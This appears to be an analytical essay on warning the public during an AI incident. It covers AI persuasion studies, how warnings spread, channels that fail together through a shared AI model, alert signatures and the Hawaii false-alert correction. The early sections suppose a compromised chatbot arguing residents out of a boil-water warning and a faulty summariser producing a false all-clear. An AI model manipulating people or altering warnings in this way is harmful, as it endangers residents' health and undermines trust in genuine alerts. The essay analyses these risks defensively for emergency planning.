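A compromised chatbot might argue with users as well as give them false answers. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that arguing openly would work much better than doing so covertly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found AI more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Among 3,160 participants, eight weeks of this shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

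The covert result eases the fear that an assistant could spend months quietly teaching people to distrust their emergency office. It is less reassuring about the day of a warning, when people ask about the warning directly. A resident who asks "Do I really need to boil it?" invites open argument. Hackenburg's earlier experiments, as Suzgun and colleagues describe them, found that AI persuades mainly by giving a lot of information, and that methods which make it more persuasive also make it less accurate. A long answer full of figures about chlorine levels and filtration might convince someone because it looks well informed.

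Neither experiment involved physical danger, so the 21 points should not be applied to a warning to boil water. People may resist giving up political opinions they have held for years, but most residents have no opinion about the state of their water this morning, and a one-line falsehood may be enough to mislead them. On the other hand, boiling a pan of water takes little effort, and some people will do it while still in doubt, whatever the chatbot's answer.

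The same ability could help if the assistant is reliable. Someone who distrusts the city might listen to an assistant that patiently explains which contaminant is in the pipes and why boiling kills it. But an office that hopes to use one this way has to test it as residents would use it. Staff should ask whether the notice is real, say that a neighbour has heard the water is fine, and keep arguing for several turns, because an assistant that answers correctly at first may later change its answer.

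## How warnings spread and when several channels fail together

An AI assistant that keeps giving correct answers under pressure is still only one channel. Emergency offices usually send a warning through several channels, and people who hear it tell others. Other channels or word of mouth can make up for a channel that fails, unless the same fault affects them too.

### Broadcast and word of mouth

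In the late 1980s George Rogers and John Sorensen, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, described two ways a warning spreads. In the broadcast process, officials reach many people at once by siren, radio, television or phone. In the other, people who have heard the warning tell relatives and neighbours, who tell others in turn. In *Emergency Warning Dissemination in a Multiplex Social Network* (2023), Koll, Lindell and colleagues call this second process contagion and model it much like an infection. Their model includes "dead ends", people who hear the warning but tell nobody, perhaps because they are busy preparing their own household, have no way to contact others, or doubt what they heard.

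Many people first hear a warning by word of mouth. In February 2017, officials in three California counties told people living below Oroville Dam to leave because its emergency spillway might fail. The spillway held, so the residents were easy to find afterwards. *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018) reports a postal survey of 835 of them. Of those who could name both the channel and the source of their first warning, 37% near the dam and 32% further downstream had heard from somebody without an official role. Only about 3% in each group first heard through social media.

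The survey is limited because only about one in six households replied, the area is mostly rural, and more people get news from social media now than in 2017. Just over half of the residents near the dam recalled being warned before the sheriff's official warning at 4:21 p.m. The news had covered trouble at the dam for five days by then, and some people answering the questionnaire eight months later had probably misremembered the time.

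How people first hear a warning also affects how many more they receive. Residents who first heard from television received about three more messages on average, whereas those who first heard in person from an official received fewer than one. Sorensen and Mileti attribute this to people acting sooner on a personal or official warning, which leaves less time to collect others. In an AI incident, the faulty system could interfere with each further message. A warning delivered in person may therefore protect people partly because they act on it before checking their phones.

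Koll and colleagues simulated how a broadcast warning spreads in two towns on the Oregon coast as people pass it on by phone, in person and on social media. The warning eventually reached a majority once the probability that a warned person would pass it on rose above a threshold of roughly 1% to 5%. The threshold was lower when the initial broadcast reached more people. It may be harder to reach during an AI incident, because the simulation assumes that everyone completely trusts every broadcast channel, and many residents won't. The simulation also found that confidence in the warning had a significant effect on how many people it reached.

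### A model of the first half hour

A simple equation combines the two processes:

dn/dt = (a + b n/N)(N − n)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- N is the number of people at risk
- n is the number who have heard the warning by time t, in minutes
- dn/dt is the number of people who hear it per minute
- N − n is the number who have not heard it yet
- a is the broadcast rate, the fraction of those people whom official channels reach each minute
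- b is the word-of-mouth rate, the further fraction who would hear each minute if nearly everyone else already knew

The equation multiplies b by n/N because only people who have heard a warning can pass it on. At the start n is zero, so people can hear the warning only from the broadcast.

Sorensen and Mileti use a version with separate time steps. In each step, an unwarned person has a chance B of hearing through at least one official channel and a chance C of hearing from someone else, and C grows with the share of people already warned. The chance of hearing either way is B + C − BC, where the last term avoids double-counting people who hear both ways. As the steps get shorter, BC shrinks faster than B or C and drops out, which leaves the equation above. Marketing researchers use the same equation, the Bass model, for the spread of new products.

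If nobody has heard the warning at the start, the solution is

n/N = (1 − e^(−(a+b)t)) / (1 + (b/a) e^(−(a+b)t))

With illustrative, unmeasured rates of a = 0.05 and b = 0.10 per minute, (a + b)t is 4.5 after 30 minutes, and e^(−4.5) is about 0.011. The informed share is then (1 − 0.011) / (1 + 2 × 0.011), or about 97%.

Suppose a faulty AI system filters posts and messages so heavily that both rates fall to a fifth of their normal values. Then (a + b)t is 0.9, e^(−0.9) is about 0.407, and the informed share after 30 minutes is 0.593 / 1.813, or about 33%. In the example city of one million, roughly 640,000 fewer people know about the water by half past twelve. Because every step takes five times as long, the warning takes two and a half hours to reach the 97% it would otherwise have reached in 30 minutes.

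| Broadcast rate a | Word-of-mouth rate b | Informed after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 70% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 33% |

The middle rows show the result when only one rate falls. When the broadcast is weak, neighbours make up for much of the loss, and a strong broadcast compensates for neighbours who keep quiet. The outcome is bad when a single fault lowers both rates, which could happen if the same model ranks the feed and summarises messages between friends.

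The model is crude. Everyone in it eventually hears the warning, whereas 11% to 14% of the Oroville respondents reported receiving none. It also keeps a and b constant, although fewer people talk to their neighbours at night. In the planning figures that Sorensen and Mileti use, the word-of-mouth rate then falls by as much as half.

A more serious weakness for an AI incident is that n includes everyone who has heard something, whichever version they heard. The false all-clear in the example city spreads by the same two processes, with its own a and b. If it appeared on phones at eight and the emergency office speaks at noon, people have had four hours to pass on the wrong message.

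How much a slow warning matters depends on the time available. Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies and concluded that most systems can deliver a warning if they have three hours or more. *Diffusion of emergency warning*, a simulation study from Oak Ridge, finds a single technology adequate when people have up to an hour. For threats that are very fast or very close, it favours sirens combined with either automatic telephone calls or tone-alert radios, which switch on when a warning arrives. The time available in an AI incident could vary just as widely. Bacteria in the tap water do more harm with every hour, but a dangerous overdose of a treatment chemical might leave only minutes to warn people.

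### Why counting channels misleads

Emergency plans usually list several warning channels, and a longer list is safer if the channels are independent. Suppose a city has four independent channels, and each reaches 60% of residents. Each misses 40%, so the share of residents missed by all four is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%, and together the channels reach about 97%.

Suppose, though, that three of the four channels are the news feed, the assistant and notifications from the utility's app, and that all three run on the failed AI model. Only the fourth, a phone alert sent from the masts, still delivers the true message, so the total reach is 60%. The warning was expected to miss about 26,000 people in the example city, but it misses 400,000, many of whom have also read that their water is safe.

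Averaging past performance doesn't reveal the problem. If the model fails on one day in a thousand, average reach over all days is still 97.4%. That average is accurate but useless for this purpose, because the city only needs to warn people about the model on days when the model has failed. An emergency office should plan around the number of people it can reach during the incident it is warning about.

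The same reasoning changes which new channel is worth buying. The choice might be between another app that reaches 60% of residents through the shared model and a local radio station that reaches 30% without using it.

| Channels | Reach on a normal day | Reach when the model has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original four | 97.4% | 60% |
| With another app on the same model | 99.0% | 60% |
| With the radio station | 98.2% | 72% |

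On a normal day the app looks like the better purchase. During the incident it adds nobody, and the radio station adds 120,000 people.

These figures are still accurate only if the working channels miss people independently, which is seldom true. Someone who is asleep misses both the phone alert and the radio, and someone who speaks little English may misunderstand both. Depending on the overlap, four working channels that each reach 60% of people could together reach anywhere from 60% to 100%. An office can find out the overlap by asking residents which channels they use. It needs to keep each person's answers together, because separate totals for each channel don't show who depends on only one.

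Researchers who study other hazards have had little reason to focus on faults shared by several channels. Sorensen and Mileti list the factors that affect how fast a warning spreads, and they rate the number and mix of channels as highly important and disruption to infrastructure as of low importance. That is reasonable for a dam that has not broken yet, because the phones still work. When the warning is about a compromised channel, disruption to infrastructure matters at least as much as the number and mix of channels.

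### What each channel needs in order to work

Cell broadcast is the basis of Wireless Emergency Alerts in the United States, Emergency Alerts in the United Kingdom and EU-Alert, the European standard that several countries have adopted under their own names. An alert originator writes a message and marks an area on a map. A government gateway checks where the message came from and passes it to the mobile networks. Their masts in that area transmit it once to every compatible phone in range, so reaching a hundred thousand phones takes no longer than reaching ten. Recipients don't need an app, and the sender doesn't need their phone numbers.

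The UK government's *Emergency alert test frequently asked questions* (2025) explains that alerts work on all 4G and 5G networks without mobile data or wifi. According to the government's guidance on the service, a phone may sound a siren for about ten seconds even when it is on silent, and each alert includes a phone number or a link to the government's website. Alerts normally reach phones without passing through a ranking or summarising system. But a resident who checks an alert with a search engine or the assistant is relying on the faulty model again. If the alert has a link that opens the official page directly, the resident can avoid this by tapping it.

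Broadcast emergency alerts interrupt radio and television programmes. In the US version, the Emergency Alert System, stations can either receive the message over the internet from the federal gateway or pick it up from other stations' broadcasts and relay it. The second route is slower and the sound gets worse at each relay, but it needs no internet connection. Phone and broadcast alerts in the United States normally start at the same gateway, so they are less independent than they seem.

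Weather radio is a network of government transmitters that broadcast forecasts and warnings around the clock. A receiver can stay silent until a coded signal for its county sets off the alarm, and most receivers can run on batteries. Only about 1% of respondents got their first warning about Oroville this way. Sirens are better at waking people, who can't turn them off, but they signal only that something is wrong. They suit places where residents already know what a siren means, such as the area around a chemical plant. Sounding them for a boil-water notice would mainly lead people to check their phones to find out why.

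Warning apps, official websites and social media can carry maps, translations and long explanations, but they all need the internet. AI can interfere with apps through notification summaries, with websites through search summaries, and with social media through ranking and moderation. An app's alerts also normally depend on a notification service run by the phone's maker or the developer of its operating system.

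| Channel | Reach | Speed | Detail | Shared dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell broadcast | Most phones in the area | Seconds to minutes | Short text, often a link | Alert gateway, masts, mains or backup power, phone software |
| Broadcast emergency alerts | People watching or listening at the time | Minutes | Short message; presenters can add more | Alert gateway or relay stations, studio power; mains power for most televisions |
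| Weather radio | Owners of a special receiver | Seconds to minutes | Spoken message | Government transmitters, backup power |
| Sirens | Mostly people outdoors nearby | Seconds | None | Control link, mains power or batteries |
| Warning apps | People who installed the app | Seconds to minutes | Long text and maps | Internet, notification service, AI summariser on some phones |
| Official websites | People who go looking | Depends on when they look | Almost unlimited | Internet, web host, AI search summaries |
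| Social media | Users whom the ranking system selects | Minutes to days | Text, pictures and video | Internet, platform, AI ranking and moderation |

The table's last column matters more than the number of channels, because channels that depend on the same system can fail together. The last three channels all need the internet and may share an AI model, and the first two may share a gateway. Weather radio and sirens share the least with the other channels, but they reach few people or tell them little.

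Some dependencies don't fit in a table. If an office drafts every message with one AI tool, that tool is a single point of failure for all seven channels. Radio adds a separate channel when the presenter reads out the office's statement, but a bulletin prepared from an AI search summary only spreads the model's version to more people. An office can find these dependencies by following one message from the duty officer to a resident and writing down every company and system that handles it.

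### What national tests have measured

In the largest US test, on October 4, 2023, FEMA, the federal emergency management agency, sent a message to phones, radio and television at about 2:20 p.m. Eastern time. CTA, a trade association for consumer electronics companies, found in its *U.S. Adult Emergency Alert Survey 2023* (2023) that 95% of adults had received it by phone and 15% by television. RAND ran a much larger survey straight after the test to check how well the alert reached different groups, according to its *Alerting the Nation* (2024). The survey had more than 80,000 respondents and found that about 91% of adults with working mobile phones had received the alert, according to The Alerting Authority, a podcast on public warnings.

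Both figures are very high, but they come from the most favourable conditions. Phone owners could not opt out of that test because it used the class of alert reserved for national emergencies, but they can turn off most alerts a city would send. FEMA had also announced the date, and everything else was working.

The broadcast half of the test shows that counting the stations that relay an alert is a poor way to measure how many people hear it. TV Technology's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve* reports that 96.6% of the stations and other companies taking part received the message and 93.6% passed it on, up from 89.3% and 87.1% two years earlier. Yet only 15% of adults heard the alert from a television, since most people aren't watching one on a Wednesday afternoon. The regulator thought the improvement in the station figures probably came from starting the test in a digital format that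 stations receive over the internet. That change also made the test depend more on the internet, though stations could still fall back on relaying the message over the air.

On November 17, 2026, the United States tested its broadcast warning system again, this time without sending the alert to phones. FEMA (2026) called the test successful the same day, before reviewing the results. Participants' detailed data are due on January 4, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted* (2026). Griffiths (2026), in *Didn't Get Tuesday's FEMA Emergency Alert Test?*, asks whether such a system can reach people who have moved to streaming and digital news. If television reached about as many adults as in 2023, most Americans will have missed the test unless they had a radio on.

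EconoTimes' *FEMA Says U.S. Alert Test Was Scheduled as Routine Exercise* (2026) reports that FEMA had to respond, the day before the test, to online claims that it signalled a blackout or hid a real emergency. FEMA posted, "No blackouts, no secret emergencies." The rumours arose even though the regulator had announced the test two months in advance. An unannounced warning about an AI system would give people much more to speculate about.

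The United Kingdom has held two national tests of its emergency alert system. After the first, in April 2023, the government said that about 7% of compatible devices had missed the alert, according to the BBC's *Around 7% of compatible devices didn't get emergency alert, government says*. The Cabinet Office (2025) told Parliament that the second, on September 7, 2025, reached 96% coverage, an increase of 6% on the first. The two figures for 2023 differ slightly, probably because one describes devices and the other network coverage. Neither includes people without a compatible phone. The system has also worked in real emergencies, including Storm Éowyn in January 2025, when about 4.5 million people in Scotland and Northern Ireland received an alert before or during the storm, according to the UK government.

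In the 2025 test, some phones displayed a garbled message, including a BBC science reporter's. According to Durbin (2025), a government spokesperson replied that the message had gone out correctly and that there was no evidence of widespread errors. Both accounts can be true, because a phone may display the text wrongly even when the mast transmits it correctly. An office that checks only what it sent would miss such errors, so its test phones are useful for cell broadcast too.

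All these tests measured reach while power, networks and platforms were working normally. Nobody has run a national test with the AI-dependent channels switched off. The best recent evidence of what happens when many channels fail together comes from an emergency unrelated to AI.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity, in places for up to ten hours. Televisions and home internet routers went off at once. Mobile masts have batteries, but most mobile networks went down within an hour or two, according to *Radio shines in the blackout* (Fernández Quijada, 2025). Because all these channels depended on the same power supply, a household with four apparently separate ways to get news (fibre broadband, two mobile phones and a television) might have had none working by mid-afternoon.

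Some networks failed worse than others. In Portugal, a company with strong backup power limited the damage, while service collapsed widely at another with weaker backup, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience* by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Portugal's telecoms regulator found that phones could still reach the emergency number wherever at least one mobile network was working, although access from fixed lines was severely restricted, according to Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts*. Having separate companies therefore gave some protection, even though they all bought electricity from the same grid.

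The core of the internet held up better during the blackout than people's connections to it. Hohlfeld's *When the Lights Went Out* describes a study of four of the region's largest exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another. Traffic fell by 33% to 70% within minutes but never stopped. Hours later, the backup generators at one large data centre began to fail, which disrupted internet routing around the world more than the blackout had. The damage depended on how many networks met inside the building, so counting data centres would not have revealed it.

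Radio stations kept broadcasting on generators. People dug out old transistor sets or gathered in groups to listen, as The Fix's *Spain-Portugal blackouts* (2025) reports. Spain's public polling institute surveyed residents within days, and CIS's *88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout* (2025) gives the results:

- 62.1% had listened to the radio that day to follow events
- 49.6% already had a battery-powered radio, and another 3.3% bought or borrowed one
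- 46.8% had none
- among those who listened, 33% did so for almost the entire time until the power came back

More people listened to the radio than had a battery-powered one, so some must have used a car radio or someone else's set. People can tell each other about a working channel, just as they can pass on a message. About 38% did not listen at all, and the survey doesn't show how many of them got the news from someone who had listened.

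Respondents were much happier with the radio than with the government. Some 89.2% rated the information from their station positively, while 59.6% thought the government had provided too little. Those dissatisfied respondents most often said they had needed more information about the cause (38.4%), ahead of when the power would return (26.3%). Officials did not yet know the cause, and by the time of the survey 26.6% blamed a deliberate act such as a cyberattack.

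Radio also depended on diesel for its generators. Portugal's civil protection service helped to supply it, according to the president of the Portuguese Broadcasting Association in Portugal Resident's *The day radio won*. He also said that the people who rushed to the supermarkets had got their information from social media. He may be right, but he represents radio stations and offered no figures, and people short of candles and bottled water had reason to go shopping whatever they had heard.

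An AI incident could follow the same course if it cut off power, or if officials shut down networks to contain an AI system, as Gruetzemacher proposes for the most severe class of incident. Any phone alert would then have to go out before the masts stopped working and tell people where to find further news.

The Iberian figures probably overstate how useful radio would be in the example city. Spaniards turned to radio because their phones had visibly stopped working. In the city, the lights are on, the phones work and the assistant still answers, so most residents have no reason to look for a radio. The power was also on at Oroville, where only 3% to 4% of respondents got their first warning from radio. A phone alert that named a local station and its frequency would give residents a reason to switch on a radio.

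## Proving that a warning is genuine and correcting a false one

A phone alert can send residents to a radio station only if they believe the alert. The emergency office in the example city has to warn residents about altered messages, but nothing on the screen distinguishes its alert from one written by a criminal, a prankster or the faulty model. Anyone who wanted people to keep drinking the water could send a message saying that the boil-water notice is fake, and residents couldn't check that either.

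Because residents can't see the threat, they depend more on authentication, a way to check that a message comes from its stated source and that nobody has altered it. Official alert systems mostly provide authentication for messages between computers, but not for the final step of delivering the alert to the public.

### From the emergency office to the phone

Official alerts to American phones and broadcasters normally pass through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a gateway that FEMA runs. According to FEMA, an emergency office makes an agreement with the agency and receives a digital certificate for its software, and a designated state official must approve its application. FEMA then decides what the office may send.

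The office writes its message in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), a digital format that lets the same alert go out over several channels at once, as FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions About IPAWS* explains. A CAP message has separate fields for the hazard, area, timing and instructions, and can refer to an earlier message that it updates or cancels.

The office's software then adds a digital signature. It reduces the message to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character. It combines the hash with a private key, a number only the office has, to produce the signature. IPAWS uses the matching public key to check the signature against the message.

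A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the public key is the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the hash is 4, the office calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 16, as the signature. IPAWS calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. A forger who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key. Real keys therefore use a number that may be more than 600 digits long, too long for any publicly known method to factor.

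IPAWS adds its own signature and passes the alert on. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026), a set of rules and proposals from the US communications regulator, describes the routes alerts take from there.

| Link | Form of the message | Proof of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency office to IPAWS | CAP | The office's signature |
| IPAWS to a radio or television station | CAP, over the internet | IPAWS's signature |
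| Other state and local systems to a station | CAP | Signature optional |
| Station to station | Audio tones and speech | None |
| IPAWS to a mobile network | CAP | IPAWS's signature |
| Mast to phone | Cell broadcast | None |
| Station to listener or viewer | Sound, text or both | None |

Stations must reject a CAP message with an invalid signature, but they may still broadcast unsigned ones. In June 2026 the FCC proposed requiring stations to reject unsigned messages too. Digital Alert Systems (2026), which sells alerting equipment and so has an interest in the outcome, supports the change. Both cite the 2023 national test, in which only 23 of 20,682 participants reported problems receiving the alert because of its signature. Stricter checking would therefore probably block few genuine alerts.

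The older relay between stations is harder to fix. A station that receives a signed alert rewrites it as a short string of codes and broadcasts them as tones, which other stations pick up. The original signature no longer matches the rewritten message, as Digital Alert Systems points out, so the relaying station would have to add its own. The FCC cites an estimate that a signature would add 8.6 seconds, and the delay could grow with each relay. Each station would also need current public keys for all the stations it listens to, which it would normally get over the internet. But the relay exists partly for emergencies in which the internet has failed. Digital Alert Systems suggests a compact signature that stations could check with stored keys.

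### Hijacked broadcasts and forged phone alerts

In 2013, intruders got into broadcasters' equipment and showed television viewers in several US states what looked like an official alert that the dead were "rising from their graves and attacking the living", as Carr (2026) recalled in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*. In 2025, other intruders took over the audio of several radio stations, including a sports station in Houston, and broadcast obscene material along with real or simulated alert tones. Avett and Sharbaugh (2025) describe the notice the FCC sent to stations that November in *FCC Alerts Broadcasters of Cybersecurity Threat*. Successful attacks continued into 2026.

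The FCC had recommended basic precautions for years, and in June 2026 it made three of them mandatory: strong passwords or an equivalent, prompt security updates, and a firewall or similar barrier. It estimates that this will cost 25,800 broadcasters and other providers no more than $26 million a year in total, or about $1,000 each. Stations have 60 days to comply once the rules appear in the Federal Register, according to *FCC Adopts New Rules to Modernize Emergency Alert System* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley.

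Compulsory signatures would not have kept the 2025 intruders off the air, because the intruders inserted their audio after the point where a station checks incoming alerts. Signed relays could, however, stop neighbouring stations from repeating forged tones.

In a laboratory test, Abou Hasna, Chendeb and El Falou (2026), in *From Spoofing to Trust*, used equipment that imitated a phone mast to send a forged alert to four phones and a tablet, and all five displayed it. The mobile standards do not require phones to check who sent an alert, because the designers wanted alerts to reach every phone in range, even one without a subscription. Bitsikas and Pöpper (2022), in *You have been warned*, found that an attacker could suppress 5G warnings as well as forge them.

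Such an attack reaches only people near the transmitter. In the example city, it could deceive people around a railway station, but not a million residents. In June 2026 the FCC decided not to require mobile networks to do more against fake masts. An industry standards body had questioned whether an attack had a realistic chance of success, and others preferred to wait for international standards work, whose latest update was published in 2023. The test by Abou Hasna and colleagues weakens the standards body's argument, although a controlled laboratory test doesn't show how an attack would fare against real masts in a busy street. Even a small forgery could do wider damage if screenshots of it led people elsewhere to doubt the genuine alert.

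### The false missile alert in Hawaii

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the whole state a false warning of an incoming missile. IPAWS distributed the alert as designed, according to PreventionWeb's *All-hazards preparedness improvement action plan and report*. A signature proves who sent a message but can't show whether the sender is right. An authorised office sent this alert and nobody altered it, so even a perfect system of signatures would have certified it as genuine.

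Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs an Overhaul* (2018) reports that a state review found the agency had begun missile-alert drills the year before the false alert without a plan for cancelling an alert or giving the all-clear. On the morning of the false alert, the night shift ran a drill without trouble. FCC staff later explained that the shift's supervisor then decided to repeat it unannounced at the shift change, to give the incoming officers practice at a difficult moment.

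At 8:05 the supervisor played a recording over the phone. It included the words "Exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill", which was not in the agency's script. A day-shift officer, who later said he had believed the threat was real, selected the template for a live alert. When the software prompted him to confirm, he did, according to WEIS Radio's *Hawaii employee who sent alert ‘claimed to believe threat’ was real*. The prompt could catch an accidental click, but not an alert sent deliberately because of a mistaken belief.

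At 8:07, phones across Hawaii displayed "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Radio and television carried the warning too.

Governor David Ige learned of the mistake two minutes later. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that his office took another 17 minutes to send out a cancellation because he did not know his Twitter password. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert in the system, which stopped the networks from sending it to more phones but did not inform anyone who had already received it. The agency's first public announcement that there was no missile came on social media at 8:20, according to the Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

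Staff were still unsure how to send a correction through the alert system. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, a federal inspector general found that they contacted FEMA twice for help, although they did not need its approval. The correction reached phones and broadcasters at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The FCC's *Preliminary Report* (2018) attributes most of that delay to the state agency's lack of preparation for a false alert.

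In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions to an Errant Warning of a Ballistic Missile Threat*, Murthy and colleagues (2019) of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared tweets posted before and after the correction. Before the correction, people tried to understand the alert and find out whether it was real. Afterwards, more of them condemned the authorities, expressed distrust or complained that they had not known what to do. Tweets are a poor sample of the population, but the attempts to check the alert match the survey in which most residents said they had looked for more information before seeking shelter.

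People who checked their phones against the television would have been misled, because both carried the same message from the same gateway. The useful evidence came from people with another source, such as Tulsi Gabbard, who had checked with state officials.

The agency fired the officer, two officials resigned, and the agency suspended a third. Fowlkes (2018) told Congress in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that the agency had also begun requiring two people to approve every test and live alert, and had worked with its software supplier on further safeguards. In its final report, the FCC recommended keeping the phrase "This is not a drill" out of future tests, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Botched missile alert inspires broad FCC recommendations*.

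A second signature would probably have prevented the false alert, since the officer's colleagues knew it was a drill. A second signature gives much less protection if both people rely on the same mistaken evidence. In an AI incident, two officers who read the same AI-written summary of incoming reports could both approve a false alert in good faith, so at least one of them should read the original reports.

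### What makes a correction work

Cancelling an alert only sends an instruction to equipment, so the people who received it also need a correction. Hawaii's agency cancelled its false alert in five minutes but took another 33 to send a correction through the same system. An office can prepare the text of a correction in advance, decide who may send it at any hour, and practise sending it. The correction should cover a somewhat wider area than the original alert, because some people who received the alert will have left the area.

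During an AI incident, the office may have to correct a false warning it issued, a warning somebody forged, or a true warning that a faulty system altered. A message such as "disregard the previous alert" works only in the first case. If a forger sent the previous alert, residents may not know which message the office means. If a summariser altered it, they may discard the true warning along with the altered version. Each correction therefore has to identify the false message by its time and content, and a prepared template should have room for both.

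People may keep using information after learning that it is false. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later correction stated that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the reports suggested another cause, such as arson.

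Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 such studies in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections removed most, but not all, of the false information's effect. They worked less well if the original source was credible, people had heard the falsehood several times, or the correction came late. They worked better if they came from the source of the falsehood. Hawaii's alert came from a highly credible source and took 38 minutes to correct, so the conditions for correcting it were poor.

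Most of these experiments used written stories with nothing at stake, and participants could not check the claims against what they saw around them. In Hawaii, no missile arrived, which soon confirmed the correction. Residents of the example city would get no such confirmation about their water, so the laboratory findings may apply more closely to them. The experiments suggest that the office should explain the error as well as deny it. The office would say that the utility never sent the notice that the supply was back to normal, and that a fault in the software that shortens notifications produced it. The experiments also support sending the correction through every channel that carried the false notice, provided that each can still carry the correction unchanged.

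A correction is also safer if it begins with what people should do, such as "Keep boiling your water". If it begins "The report that your water is safe is false", a summariser could drop the last two words when shortening it.

A forged correction can do more harm than a forged warning. Boiling water because of a fake notice wastes a few minutes, but stopping because of a fake all-clear may make someone ill. When a precaution is easy and low-risk, people can sensibly start on a single credible warning and continue until at least two unrelated channels carry the all-clear. This doesn't work for burdensome or risky actions. A forged alert telling people to withdraw their savings could harm them and their bank before anyone corrected it.

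### Which checks an ordinary person can use

**Signed alerts verified on the phone** would require the least effort from residents. The phone would store the public keys of official bodies, check each alert without an internet connection, and display a mark if the signature was valid. A signature would fit in the alert. According to Abou Hasna and colleagues, a phone alert can have up to 15 pages of 82 bytes each, or 1,230 bytes. A 360-character message in basic Latin text takes about 315 bytes, and an RSA signature with a 2,048-bit key takes another 256.

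In practice, network operators, phone makers and governments would have to agree on a standard, and older phones might never support it. For years, many genuine alerts would arrive on phones that could not verify them, and a resident might take the missing mark as proof of a forgery. Most people might also not notice that the mark was missing. In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) removed an image that was supposed to show online banking customers that the site was genuine, and 23 of the 25 participants using their own accounts still entered their passwords. A phone that blocked or clearly labelled alerts with failed signatures would protect people better than one that relied on them to look for a mark.

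Abou Hasna and colleagues propose a check that needs no signature. After receiving an alert, the phone listens to neighbouring masts, preferably those of other networks, and labels the alert unverified if none of them is sending it. This worked in a prototype, though not on commercial phones. The phone also labelled an alert unverified if it could find no other mast, so genuine alerts could get this label in the countryside or during a power cut. The method can't detect a false alert like Hawaii's, which every mast was sending.

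**Content credentials** are signed records attached to a picture, video or sound file, showing who produced it and how they edited it. They could help a newsroom check a video in which the mayor appears to call off the boil-water notice. They are less useful to residents. Platforms may strip the record when someone uploads the file, and many genuine videos have none, so a missing record proves little. The original credentials also don't apply to a chatbot's summary, because it is a new text, just as an alert's signature no longer matches after a station rewrites the alert.

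**Codes agreed in advance** work within small groups. A family can choose a word to ask for when a voice on the phone sounds like a relative, and an emergency office can do the same with hospitals and radio stations. A citywide code has to reach every household, so a forger could easily get it too. Even a secret code is safe only until its first use, because anyone who hears it can attach it to another message. A digital signature can't be reused this way because it depends on the message's text, but people need a computer to check it. Schechter and colleagues' results also suggest that many people wouldn't notice if the code was missing.

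**Call-back numbers** let people check an alert by ringing the office on a number they already have, such as one printed on a water bill. A number or link in the alert itself is not a reliable check, because a forger could have supplied it. The weakness is capacity. If 2% of the example city's million residents rang within an hour and each call took two minutes, the office would need about 670 people answering without a break. A recorded message would need far fewer staff, but the phone lines could still become congested. The office could keep a separate staffed line for schools, care homes and broadcasters, which can each pass the answer on to many people.

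**Agreement across unrelated channels** is the best check for most residents, because people already look for confirmation and need no new equipment. Choosing channels that don't share a source is difficult. A resident could compare the alert with a local radio station whose reporter has spoken to the water engineer, or with a printed notice at a school. The office can help by telling residents before any emergency which other places to check, since a forged alert could name fake ones.

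Under stress, an ordinary person can realistically use an automatic check on their phone, a familiar number with a recorded message, or one unrelated channel they already know. Codes and content credentials are better left to organisations that can train staff to use them.

### What the cryptography statement means for alerts

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Three days earlier, eight companies, including Apple and Google, had backed the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Anthropic's *Joint statement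 on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers, and the weaknesses don't affect the standards for it that NIST, the US standards institute, has adopted.

The public can't check the claim and depends on outside confirmation. *The Record* reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in use, but saw no immediate threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) takes the agency's statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

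The statement does not show that anyone can forge a signed alert. The affected algorithms might keep messages secret rather than sign them, or they might be signature schemes that IPAWS doesn't use. According to Bloomingbit, the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, the full-sized version of the toy example above. That is reassuring for any alert system that uses RSA-2048, but it doesn't cover other schemes.

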